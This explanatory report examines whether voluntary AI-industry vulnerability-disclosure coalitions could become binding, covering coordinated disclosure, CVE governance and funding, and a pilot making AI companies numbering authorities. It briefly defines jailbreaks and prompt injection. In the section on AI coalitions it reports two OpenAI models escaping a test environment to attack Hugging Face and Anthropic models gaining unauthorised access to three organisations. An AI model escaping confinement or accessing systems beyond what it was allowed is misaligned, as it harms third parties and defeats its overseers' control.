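# Whether voluntary vulnerability-disclosure coalitions in the AI industry become binding standards

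## What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and what would make it binding?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a flaw to the product's maintainer first and publishing it later, on an agreed or announced timetable. Security researchers, software companies and governments use it for flaws that an attacker could exploit. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and companies, has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

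AI models now find such flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic keeps a public tally of the vulnerabilities its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew that 629 of them, about one in eight, had been fixed. The true backlog may be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and these may include false alarms.

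AI companies have responded by forming coalitions to share flaws, incidents and defences. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed an open letter calling for a collective defence against AI-driven attacks. The signatories ask the developers of the most capable models for funding, training and access to those models, but the letter commits nobody to a sum, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). Nearly all of the coalitions' arrangements are also voluntary. Whether they stay voluntary depends on what "binding" means, which is easier to see after following a single flaw through the process.

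### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in an AI system that someone can use to break its security. Under the definition in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy, which may be implicit. For example, a flaw that lets strangers read your email counts even if no written policy forbids it.

In a hypothetical case, a free software library opens image files, and thousands of programs, from phone apps to hospital record systems, contain a copy of it. A researcher (the finder) feeds it damaged pictures and notices that one makes it crash. The picture's header gives a false size, so the library sets aside too little memory and then writes past the end of it. An attacker could craft a picture that runs his own code on the machine of anyone who opens it.

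The finder privately sends the maintainer (the person or company that looks after the code) a report with the affected version, the picture and instructions for repeating the crash. If the maintainer never answers, or if the same flaw affects products from forty companies, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The coordinator looks for contacts, mediates disputes and tries to keep everyone on one timetable, which is hard when forty parties write to each other separately.

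Next the maintainer validates the report, checking whether the crash is real, whether somebody has already reported it, and how urgent it is compared with the rest of the queue. If the report is valid, the maintainer writes a patch and the finder confirms that it stops the crash. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers within a set scope, gives the flaw a public identifier made up of the letters CVE, the year and a serial number. The hospital and the app maker can use this identifier to tell that they are dealing with the same flaw. The maintainer then publishes an advisory that lists the identifier, the affected versions and the patch.

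The user still has to install the patch. Until she does, the advisory mostly helps attackers, so some finders withhold the full technical details for a while after the fix is released.

In practice, according to Anthropic's tally, some flaws receive an identifier before a patch exists, and some maintainers ship a fix without ever publishing an advisory. CERT/CC therefore treats CVD as a process with no single defining event. Those involved repeatedly ask what to do with what they know, who else needs to know it, and when. The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know.

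### Why finders wait, and why they set a date

CERT/CC argues for waiting because publishing on the first day, though simpler, would give attackers the method while users could do little except switch the software off.

But waiting to publish protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw, and the finder can't check whether anyone does. CERT/CC warns that if one person can find a flaw, someone else can too, and that leaks become more likely as more people know the secret and as they keep it longer. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to publish sooner. AI probably makes independent discovery more common, since anyone with a comparable model can use it to search the same code.

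A disclosure date also puts pressure on the maintainer. In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies to start accepting vulnerability reports from outsiders. The directive explains that a reporter who hears nothing back may assume no fix is coming and go public to force one. It also reminds agencies that anyone who holds the information can publish it at any time. This freedom to publish is the closest thing CVD has to a penalty of its own, and reporters can use it without a contract or a court.

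The length of the disclosure window, the time a finder gives a maintainer before publishing, is a matter of convention, so Anthropic and OpenAI can differ on it without breaking a rule. CERT/CC says no formula for setting the window minimises the harm. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a window of 90 days for reports made before 2027 and a much shorter one for later reports, whereas OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timeline open-ended by default.

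Two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC set out good practice. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a maintainer should receive reports and tell users about the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, from verifying a report to developing the fix, releasing it and following up. Its guidance also includes setting a target schedule for developing fixes and guarding against details getting out early.

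Neither standard is legally binding by itself. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) is addressed to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", and the foreword to ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) refers to the voluntary nature of standards. Both documents still contain requirements. Under 30111, a vendor "shall" develop and maintain an internal policy for handling vulnerabilities, which applies to a company that has decided to follow the standard or has promised a customer that it will. Anyone with power over a company can use the standards as ready-made text, and 30111 suggests that customers draw on it when they tell suppliers what they require.

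### What the AI coalitions handle

CVD developed to handle flaws like the one in the image library. The AI coalitions handle such flaws and two other things, which fit the process less well.

Flaws that AI models find in ordinary software fit coordinated disclosure almost perfectly. The steps after discovery are the same whether a person or a model finds the flaw, and the report goes to the same maintainer. The difficulty is the number of findings. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many of its models' findings it can report, and maintainers then have to check each report again.

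Flaws in AI systems themselves are harder to handle. Some are conventional security holes, such as a model file built to attack the program that loads it. Others arise only in language models. A jailbreak is an input that defeats the model's safeguards. A prompt injection is an instruction, often planted in a web page or document, that the model follows as if it came from the user. Companies accept reports of these flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) lists 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from AI vendors' disclosure policies, including 14 entries for prompt injection and 11 for jailbreaks. But which of these flaws qualify is unsettled. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts only three of them through its vulnerability programme, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reporting channels that also proposes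 a common form.

The remedy is also different. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retrain it or add a filter, and users have nothing to install. But the developer often cannot show that a reworded version of the same attack will fail, so calling the flaw "fixed" is a weaker claim than it was for the image library. One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues point out that companies do not by default pass such reports to each other, so the finder has to notify each affected developer separately.

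Coordinated disclosure is least suited to incidents in which AI agents, which are models that can run programs, use the internet or act through other tools, exceed their limits. The Korea Times reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a confined testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic later discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. About three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, was planning a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

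Such an incident leaves no patch to issue, because it came from the way a model behaved in a particular setting, with particular tools and permissions. The agents may well have used ordinary vulnerabilities on the way, and those can go through CVD. But the incident itself involves no faulty code that other people also run, no affected version to list and nothing for a hospital to install, so a CVE identifier would be of little use. The developer can change its model or its test environment, but that fix stays inside the company. Other developers could use an account of what happened, what the agents had access to and which safeguards failed. An account of a near miss, where the agent almost got out, would be nearly as useful.

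This also removes CVD's informal penalty, the threat that the finder will publish. In the image library example, an outsider has the facts and can publish them without the maintainer's consent. After an agent incident, the developer usually holds the records, and the victim may not know who was responsible or even that anything happened. A near miss has no victim. A disclosure window does not help when nobody outside the company knows enough to start it, so the case for compulsory disclosure looks stronger for incidents than for software flaws. Incidents are also where the existing process is least useful as a model for legislation.

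### Five degrees of obligation

Obligations in this field come in at least five strengths, which differ in what a party loses by refusing, so the terms "voluntary" and "compulsory" are too coarse for this discussion.

1. Shared custom: finders commonly give maintainers time before publishing, and one that publishes at once risks its good name and little else.
2. Membership rule: partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for security work, originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Since May 2026, Quartz (2026) reports, they may share them with outsiders if they observe responsible-disclosure standards.
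3. Contract or purchasing condition: a hospital can write ISO/IEC 30111 into its terms of purchase, and a supplier that signs and then ignores reports is in breach.
4. Administrative directive: CISA's 2020 directive gave US federal agencies 180 days to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports.
5. Statute with penalties: Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, a law that provides for fines, requires reports of serious incidents involving certain AI systems.

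A rule is binding if it carries a penalty that a party cannot avoid simply by declining to take part. Customs are not binding in this sense, and membership rules usually aren't either, because a member can resign. Contracts are a borderline case, because a supplier is free not to bid, but it may lose a lot of money by not bidding if the customer is the US government.

Federal law defines a binding operational directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency", in the passage that CISA quoted in its notice on the draft of the 2020 directive. Agencies have a legal duty to comply and cannot withdraw. CISA undertakes to monitor them and says that it "may take actions for non-compliance", but does not name any. The directives bind government agencies, not frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models). In the newest one, issued in June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered agencies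 to repair their riskiest vulnerabilities first and within prescribed times, and offered the approach to everybody else as a set of "practical tools". Agencies must also check that their contracts with outside suppliers allow them to comply, so a directive of this kind would probably reach an AI company mainly through contract terms.

### Three routes to binding force

The coalitions' voluntary standards could become binding in three ways, which would leave AI companies in quite different positions.

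A coalition could enforce its own disclosure rules without legislation if it controlled something its members need. Access to a model like Mythos is a plausible candidate, because a partner that broke the rules could presumably be shut out, and would then be defending its systems with weaker tools than its competitors have. The penalty affects only organisations that want what the coalition controls, so it would not work on a rival developer with a comparable model.

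A government can also write the coalition's rules into law, either by copying the text or through adoption by reference, where a law, directive or contract makes a voluntary scheme compulsory by citing it. CISA's 2020 directive stops just short of adoption by reference. CISA wrote the required actions to be in harmony with international standards and recommends ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 as guidance, but agencies are only required to take the actions listed in the directive itself. If that list had included "conform to ISO/IEC 29147", the voluntary standard would have become compulsory for every agency covered.

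Alternatively, a separate compulsory regime can develop alongside the coalition, with its own definitions, deadlines and recipients. The AI Act's reporting duty is an example, since it does not depend on coalition membership. Companies then have a legal duty to report, but the coalition's standards remain voluntary. That may satisfy someone who only wants incidents to reach a regulator, but the answer to whether the coalitions become binding standards is closer to no. The legal duty could even weaken the coalitions if members come to treat the legal minimum as all they need to share.

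## Who runs the CVE programme, and on what authority?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme issues identifiers that a law making disclosure compulsory would probably rely on, since no other public numbering system has nearly the same reach. But the programme has no statute of its own. It operates under a contract between CISA and MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, and under rules that participants accept when they join.

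### Who decides what

MITRE proposed a shared list of vulnerabilities in a white paper for a research workshop and launched the programme in 1999, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). The CVE Foundation (2025) reports that the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paid for the programme at first, and that CISA pays now. Several members of the programme's Board founded the Foundation, a non-profit, in the hope of moving the programme there.

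CVE Numbering Authorities now write most of the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 502 of them at the end of March 2026, including software companies, open-source projects, bug bounty firms and national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), the authority with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to number a flaw, and that is often the company that makes the product. If the maintainers of the image library had become a numbering authority, they would number their own flaw and write its public record. If no authority's scope covered the library, the finder could turn to an authority of last resort, which has a broader scope.

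Roots oversee groups of numbering authorities, and top-level Roots oversee the Roots. MITRE is the Secretariat, a top-level Root and a numbering authority of last resort.

| Body | What it can decide | Who can overrule or restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering authority | Whether a report within its scope describes a vulnerability; the identifier and the record | Its Root reviews serious or repeated breaches of the rules; the Board may revoke its status |
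| Authority of last resort | The same, over a broader scope | Its top-level Root can add rules for it; the Board |
| Root | The scope of its numbering authorities; extra rules for them; scope disputes at first instance | A top-level Root must approve the extra rules; the Secretariat has final approval of scopes |
| Secretariat (MITRE) | Final approval of scopes; daily operations | The Board, when a scope dispute reaches it |
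| Board | Changes and exceptions to the rules; the last word on scope disputes; loss of status | Nobody, under the rules |
| CISA | Whether to fund the programme, and on what terms | Congress and the Department of Homeland Security, through the budget |

On paper, the Board is the highest body in the programme, but CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes the 24-member Board as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final operational decisions. Both can be true if the Board controls the rules while MITRE controls the staff and servers. The division of authority between them has also changed over the years. An old procedure, the CVE Program's *Adding and Removing CVE Board Members*, let MITRE remove people from the Board. At a later Board meeting, members still insisted that changes to the governing documents needed more than the Secretariat's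 approval. CISA is also represented on the Board, with at least three officials listed as members in August (CVE Board, 2026).

The programme's rules are conditions of membership rather than binding rules, because none of these bodies has any power over a company that stays out. Even a numbering authority that lost its status for breaking the rules would keep selling software, and someone else would number its flaws.

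The rules also leave out most of what people mean by coordinated disclosure. A numbering authority must publish its disclosure policy, but the programme doesn't require any particular policy, so a company could promise finders a window of 30 days or 300 and comply either way. In 27 years, the programme has standardised only how to name and describe a flaw.

### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the Board in a letter that funding for the programme was about to expire. In the letter, quoted by MeriTalk, he said he expected damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure". The contract ended the next day, and the government appeared to have no intention of renewing it. MITRE told The Record (*CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*) that after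 a lapse nobody could add new records and the website would eventually go offline, but old records would remain on GitHub.

That evening CISA used an option in its $57.8 million contract with MITRE to keep the programme running for another 11 months, until 16 March 2026, and it announced this on Wednesday morning. In the hours before the announcement, a group of Board members had announced plans to break away and continue the programme under the CVE Foundation. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) noted that the Foundation's website was less than a day old and held only a press release, although the founders said they had spent the past year working on a plan to move CVE to a non-profit.

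CISA didn't answer The Record's questions about what would happen after March. Budget pressure is a plausible cause of the episode. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* reported that the agency expected large cuts and had already ended several other contracts or let them expire. At the next opportunity, CISA's representatives told the CVE Board that support for the programme went "straight up to the top" of their department.

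### Who should own it

Five months later CISA set out why it should keep the programme. Andersen, the agency's head of cybersecurity, argues in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that national defence needs a government-led system for identifying vulnerabilities, and that a private owner would put shareholders ahead of security. CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit depends on CVE identifiers. The accompanying strategy also raises the concern that software companies have to choose between telling their customers about a flaw and protecting their reputation.

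Government sponsorship doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Software companies have for years numbered the flaws in their own products and written the records while CISA funded the programme. Public ownership can, however, stop those companies from also controlling the rules and the infrastructure. The Foundation wants a charity rather than an industry consortium. But a charity would still need donors, most obviously governments and large software companies, so I expect much of CISA's worry to return in another form.

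In The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate*, anonymous board members disputed that CISA had ever been the programme's steward and described the US government as one of about 470 contributors. Other contributors do write most of the records. In the six months to 18 September 2025, US taxpayers paid for about 2,264 of nearly 23,500 new records, or 9.6%. But that share is a poor measure of control, because every contributor publishes through systems that MITRE runs under the CISA contract. If the contract had lapsed in April, publication of the other 90% would have stopped too.

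This is also the best argument for the Foundation's side. The Foundation objects to tying a resource the whole world uses to "a single government sponsor", and the April letter showed how little notice the world would get. Other governments drew the same lesson. In Singapore, RSIS's *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025) warned against global dependence on a single registry.

CISA and the Foundation were closer than their rhetoric suggested. In its strategy, CISA promised to look at ways to diversify the funding and to give international partners a larger role. The Foundation replied that the two had "compatible goals".

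### The settlement of 2026

The March 2026 deadline passed quietly. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and on 21 January the Board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March". According to CSO Online's sources, CVE also moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member and co-founder of the Foundation, said that the programme used to compete for leftover money. He now seemed in less of a hurry to replace the existing arrangement: "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

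Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the new budget line protects the programme. The account relies on unnamed sources and on Allor's understanding of the change. The line is also in the budget of an agency that, according to SC Media (2026), lost more than a thousand staff and nearly $500 million in 2025.

The CVE Board approves the programme's rules, but its members haven't seen CISA's contract with MITRE, so they don't know what CISA is paying MITRE to do and can't tell whether MITRE is doing it. One member has asked for the contract at several meetings. The Board's minutes record another request, which the Secretariat said it could not meet, and CSO Online reports that MITRE cited legal protections around the agreement. A source close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". A member also filed a freedom-of-information request. CSO Online reported that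 the request had gone unanswered, while the member told the Board that the government had denied it for lacking detail. The two accounts may date from different times.

The settlement did not end the argument about money either. IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026) reports that at a conference that spring, Board member Katie Noble of Intel said funding was still a large problem, and fellow member Lisa Olson of Microsoft complained that it takes "forever" to get anything done. In April, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik told another conference, "Funding has never been an issue." That is hard to reconcile with the events of the previous April, though it may be true of the new contract.

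Congress could give the programme a firmer legal basis by writing CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill, a proposal DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*. By August, CISA officials were warning against rules that might keep the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The House has passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A statute would make the programme less likely to lapse by accident, but it would not reduce the programme's dependence on one government and might increase it.

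### More records than anyone forecast

Meanwhile, the number of CVE records grew faster than forecasters expected. The programme published 48,171 in 2025. In February 2026, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, forecast about 50,000 for the year, and in April Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast 70,135. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the count had passed 67,000 by 18 September and that CVEForecast.org projected about 96,000 by the end of December. That works out at roughly 310 new records a day from mid-April to mid-September, compared with 132 a day in 2025.

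AI explains part of this growth, and probably most of the recent acceleration, but it can't explain all of the longer trend. Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database, a US government service that builds on CVE records, rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, before models such as Mythos arrived. CISA (2025) credits much of the earlier growth to its recruitment of numbering authorities, since more flaws receive identifiers when more organisations are allowed to issue them.

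CISA calls that period the programme's "Growth Era" and wants a "Quality Era" to follow. Its framework of September 2026 divides quality into four dimensions and suggests ways to measure each:

- **Governance:** how quickly the programme makes decisions, and how many conflicts of interest it finds and resolves.
- **Participation:** the number and variety of active numbering authorities and Roots, and how many people join the working groups.
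- **Data infrastructure:** how reliably the systems run, and how often submitted records fail validation.
- **Record content:** the share of records that meet defined criteria, and how often somebody has to correct one after publication.

The framework sets no targets or deadlines for any of these. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck asked in IT Pro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program* what error rate would be acceptable and how quickly numbering authorities should respond. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence, told Starks (2026) in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that many of the suggested measures could be calculated today, but nobody shares the results. Without a starting figure, CISA could call almost any later figure an improvement.

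Some of the missing detail may come from inside the programme. The CVE Consumer Working Group's draft *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* starts with the tasks that people use CVE records for. It identifies the information each task needs and how that information can fail, then defines a measure for each failure.

The CVE programme can measure the quality of vulnerability records more easily than it can enforce it. Its one real penalty is to revoke a numbering authority's status, but another authority, quite possibly MITRE as an authority of last resort, would then have to take over the work. With so many records arriving, the Board has good reason to tolerate poor ones.

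### The database on top, and the alternatives beside it

A hospital may learn little from a CVE record alone. According to a commentator on Energy Central, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable identifier for the affected product. The hospital's scanning software uses the product identifier to match a record to installed programs. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing" share of new records lack this identifier, and that nothing in CISA's framework will change this.

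In April 2025, NIST deferred work on pre-2018 records to deal with its backlog, and in 2026 it narrowed the database's work further. As NIST adds less, each record depends more on what the numbering authority put in it at the start. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system, which suggests that they don't think NIST can repair the database on its own.

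The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* makes a more ambitious proposal. It recommends a shared global successor with broader and more open governance, which other countries would help pay for and run. This is difficult because those countries have had free use of a system that the United States funds, and the new contract makes a successor less urgent.

Europe has already built two different alternatives. The EU Vulnerability Database, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives Europeans a source of data under their own control, but it organises its entries by CVE identifier and so relies on CVE to keep issuing numbers. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched the other, GCVE, during the April crisis. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes GCVE as decentralised, so identifiers need not all come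 from one central operator. That removes the single point of failure but makes it more likely that one flaw ends up with two names, which is the problem MITRE set out to solve in 1999.

ENISA says it remains committed to CVE but admits it cannot see how the programme's funding works. According to CSO Online's source, some Europeans have begun discussing amending the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law that imposes reporting duties on makers of digital products, so that it refers to an identifier managed by ENISA instead.

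### What a regulator takes on with the identifier

The European discussion is about adoption by reference and what else comes with it. Suppose a regulator required software companies to report every vulnerability in their products within three days after it receives a CVE identifier. The rule looks convenient because the identifier is public, and both the regulator and the companies can check it.

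But a company that is also a numbering authority would make the first decision about when the three days begin. The programme expects authorities to assign an identifier within 72 hours, a figure that is widely cited, but according to the CVE Board's minutes, that period is meant to start only once the authority has decided that the flaw is a vulnerability. A company that took longer to decide would therefore delay its obligation to the regulator. The Board could also change the definition the law relies on. It has to consult the programme's participants first, but a regulator may not be one of them.

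A lapse in funding would be worse, because the programme would stop issuing identifiers and a law of this kind would then create no new duties. The programme came within a day of such a lapse in April 2025, and a regulator outside the United States would have had no say in the matter.

Careful drafting can avoid most of these problems. The law can define "vulnerability" itself, count the reporting deadline from when the company learns of the flaw, and require a CVE identifier or a recognised equivalent only as a label. If the numbering fails, companies must still report flaws, but the reports become harder to match. This approach gives the regulator more work, including deciding what counts as a vulnerability, which it had hoped to leave to the CVE programme.

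That decision is especially awkward for AI. Cerkovnik wants companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be better represented in the programme, and an ENISA official has said that he would welcome AI companies as numbering authorities. In that role, they could be the first to decide which flaws in their own models receive an identifier. The current rules also advise against treating a way around a detection system as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern it missed. A jailbreak that gets past a model's safety filter looks a lot like such a case. A developer could therefore refuse it an identifier without obviously breaking a rule, and a law that relied on CVE identifiers would then not cover it.

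## How can a scheme without legal force become compulsory?

A voluntary scheme can become harder to refuse without any new statute. Its operators can tighten the conditions of membership, or an organisation with power over others, such as a government agency or a bank, can require them to comply. Both have happened with the CVE programme.

### From "should" to "must"

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. In the rules, "MUST" marks a mandatory clause and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. One recommendation is to give separate identifiers to vulnerabilities that a maintainer can fix independently.

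At least one numbering authority had started putting several vulnerabilities into a single record, citing efficiency and rising volume, according to the CVE Board's minutes of 5 August, which don't name it. GitHub, also a numbering authority, had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026). GitHub's Madison Ficorilli believed this was already an annual record for any authority.

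Bundling saves work for whoever writes the record but makes it less useful to everyone else. If the maintainers of the image library put five flaws under one identifier and attackers start using one of them, a hospital can't tell from the identifier which flaw is under attack. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) summarise a July forum at which Jerry Gamblin argued that the rising count was no catastrophe and stressed that CVE is a naming programme. On that view, extra names do little harm, but a name shared by five flaws is a bad one because it doesn't distinguish between them.

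In early August the CVE Board was still considering whether it needed clearer requirements. By 2 September it planned to review every provision connected with the principle of one vulnerability per identifier, change "SHOULD" to "MUST" where appropriate, and hold a one-week vote on the result. The minutes, which went out on 9 October, still listed the vote as a task, so they don't show whether the change passed.

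Changing that one word may achieve less than it seems to. Another clause in version 4.2.0 recommends a single identifier when the authority is uncertain whether there are one or two flaws, and the rules leave the number to the authority's judgement. If those provisions remain, an overworked authority could often claim to be uncertain. The new wording would work more reliably against an authority that bundles flaws openly, as this one did, than against one that does so without saying so.

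The rules also forbid the Board from applying changes retroactively to published records. Yet the Board asked the Secretariat to identify known bundled records so that it could apply the requirement consistently once the change took effect. Perhaps the Board hopes that authorities will split the old records voluntarily, which the rules allow.

The programme has tightened its rules before, though not steadily. In July 2024, the Board voted that pages with vulnerability information "SHOULD NOT" require a login, and postponed the choice between "should" and "must", according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). Version 4.2.0 of the rules uses "MUST NOT". In May 2025, a Board member offered to loosen a draft by turning its "must" statements into recommendations, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025).

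Membership rules can change faster than most legislatures can act. When version 4.0 of the CVE rules replaced the old ones in 2024, numbering authorities had 90 days to adapt (CVE Program, 2024). Version 4.2.0 took effect five days after its approval.

### What removal costs

The September plan also includes a formal escalation path for authorities that break the rules. They would first receive notice, then face corrective action or retraining, then progressively stronger consequences, and finally possible removal.

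The programme currently has few sanctions short of revoking an authority's status. One applies when an authority announces a flaw but doesn't publish the record within 72 hours. Its Root may then have an authority of last resort publish the record, and that authority may take ownership of it. Moderate, escalating penalties would probably be more credible than expulsion alone, because the programme would be reluctant to expel a company that writes thousands of its records.

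An authority that loses its status no longer gets the first chance to number flaws within its scope, and it can no longer announce them with identifiers it assigned in advance. According to the CVE Board's August minutes, the programme takes back any identifiers the authority has reserved but not used, and rejects them. Somebody else then decides whether a report about the authority's product describes a vulnerability, and writes the description that customers read. This loss of control is embarrassing for a large software company, but the company isn't fined.

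A company that never joins forgoes the privileges of membership and has no obligations to the programme, but it can't stop other authorities from assigning numbers to flaws in its products. Membership therefore gives a company influence over records that will exist anyway. That is a good reason to join, and it probably helps to explain why the programme had more than 530 numbering authorities by August. Membership is still voluntary, and a member that finds the new "MUST" too burdensome can resign.

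### The pilot for AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to become numbering authorities in the CVE Program in 2026. The programme gave them temporary status, Cybersecurity Dive reports, so that they could assign identifiers to flaws their models discover in certain software made by others. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a six-month term that ends with a formal review, after which the programme can continue, change, expand, extend or end the pilot.

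A participating company accepts the ordinary rules first. These include:

- staying within a scope that the programme has approved;
- publishing a disclosure policy;
- offering a way to request identifiers that is free of terms that get in the way of assigning them, which is new in version 4.2.0;
- publishing each record within 72 hours of announcing the flaw, with at least one product, a description and a public reference;
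- not refusing an identifier solely because the product uses AI.

The pilot adds duties that other numbering authorities don't have. A person must validate each finding, and the company must check for duplicates and provide reproducible evidence. Where feasible, it must propose a fix or another remedy, unless the maintainer has said such proposals are unwelcome, and it must help with reasonable questions about alternatives. It must also consider whether a flaw matters when the software is used in practice, and must not assign an identifier if the attack works only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance.

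The ordinary rules let each authority decide what its disclosure policy contains, but the pilot adds requirements. A company in the pilot must have a documented coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for flaws of medium and high severity, and must notify the maintainer before it publishes. Notifying the maintainer first was a shared custom, and it is now a condition of membership for two of the largest AI companies.

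The CVE Board discussed objections to the pilot on 19 August. Its minutes mention concerns about the pilot's purpose and terminology, its place in the existing system, and how it handles scope, duplicates, disclosure and credit. They don't record who objected or what each side wanted. The Board repeated that the pilot operates within existing rules and asked a small group to recommend adjustments or confirm that none were needed.

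The texts suggest why scope is a sensitive subject. An AI company with a capable model could find flaws in almost any program, so its work could overlap with that of hundreds of other numbering authorities. The pilot therefore bars the company from assigning an identifier to a flaw in a product whose supplier is itself a numbering authority. If the product's security policy names a different authority, the company must work with that one first, unless restrictive terms make this impossible. It must tell other suppliers that they may choose an authority. If nobody else has assigned the identifier and published the record after 72 hours, the company may do so itself.

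Read literally, the last provision would let an AI company publish a record three days after contacting a small open-source project. The company's own disclosure process should prevent that, as Anthropic's 90-day window does for now. But the pilot requires a disclosure process without setting a minimum window, so another participant could set a much shorter one.

Duplicates will become more common as several companies search the same code. Under the ordinary rules, authorities that know about the same unpublished flaw should agree on who numbers it, and if they can't, their lowest shared Root decides. This works when the authorities know about each other, but two AI companies that keep their findings secret until the maintainer has a fix may not know they have found the same flaw.

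Credit affects reputation, and for AI companies it also serves as marketing. The rules forbid crediting any person, organisation or tool in a record's description, but the record format has an optional field for credits. The scope rules often require another authority to number the flaw, and the AI company then depends on that authority to fill in the field.

The pilot's rules are stricter than the ordinary ones, but the penalty for breaking them is weak. The programme could let a participant's temporary status lapse, which is easier than revoking a permanent one, but the company would still have its model and findings and could ask other authorities for identifiers. CISA also has reasons to keep the companies involved. GovExec (2026) reports that CISA official Lindsey Cerkovnik said the programme may need to bring people with AI expertise into its leadership because of the pilot, and that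 narrow rules about who may serve could get in the way.

The pilot concerns the companies' role as researchers. If they later assigned identifiers to flaws in their own models, the August revision would give them slightly different grounds for refusing one to a jailbreak. In the clause on bypassing detection systems, the revision removes the older exception for products that claim to detect the pattern being used. It instead gives two examples of bypasses that may count as vulnerabilities, one where the detection technique is "fundamentally ineffective" and one where its implementation has a specific flaw. Developers and researchers could argue for a long time over whether a safety filter that fails against many rewordings is fundamentally ineffective. The rules say that an authority that can't reach a clear decision "SHOULD" assign an identifier, which is also a recommendation and not a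 requirement.

### Making somebody else's scheme compulsory

A body with power over the people who have to comply can adopt a scheme by reference without the cooperation of those who run it. The main examples differ in who has to comply and whether the duty falls on the software's maintainer or its user.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What refusal can cost | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
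| CISA's directive of 2020 (BOD 20-01): publish a disclosure policy | Federal civilian agencies | Breach of a legal duty; unspecified action by CISA | The maintainer: the agency answers for its own systems |
| CISA's directive of 2021 (BOD 22-01): fix listed exploited flaws by a set date | Federal civilian agencies | Breach of a legal duty | The user |
| CISA's directive of 2026 (BOD 26-04): fix the riskiest flaws first | Federal civilian agencies | Breach of a legal duty | The user |
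| PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard | Businesses that handle card payments | Charges and, in the end, the ability to take cards | Mostly the user |
| A disclosure policy as a purchasing condition | Suppliers that want the contract | The contract | The maintainer |

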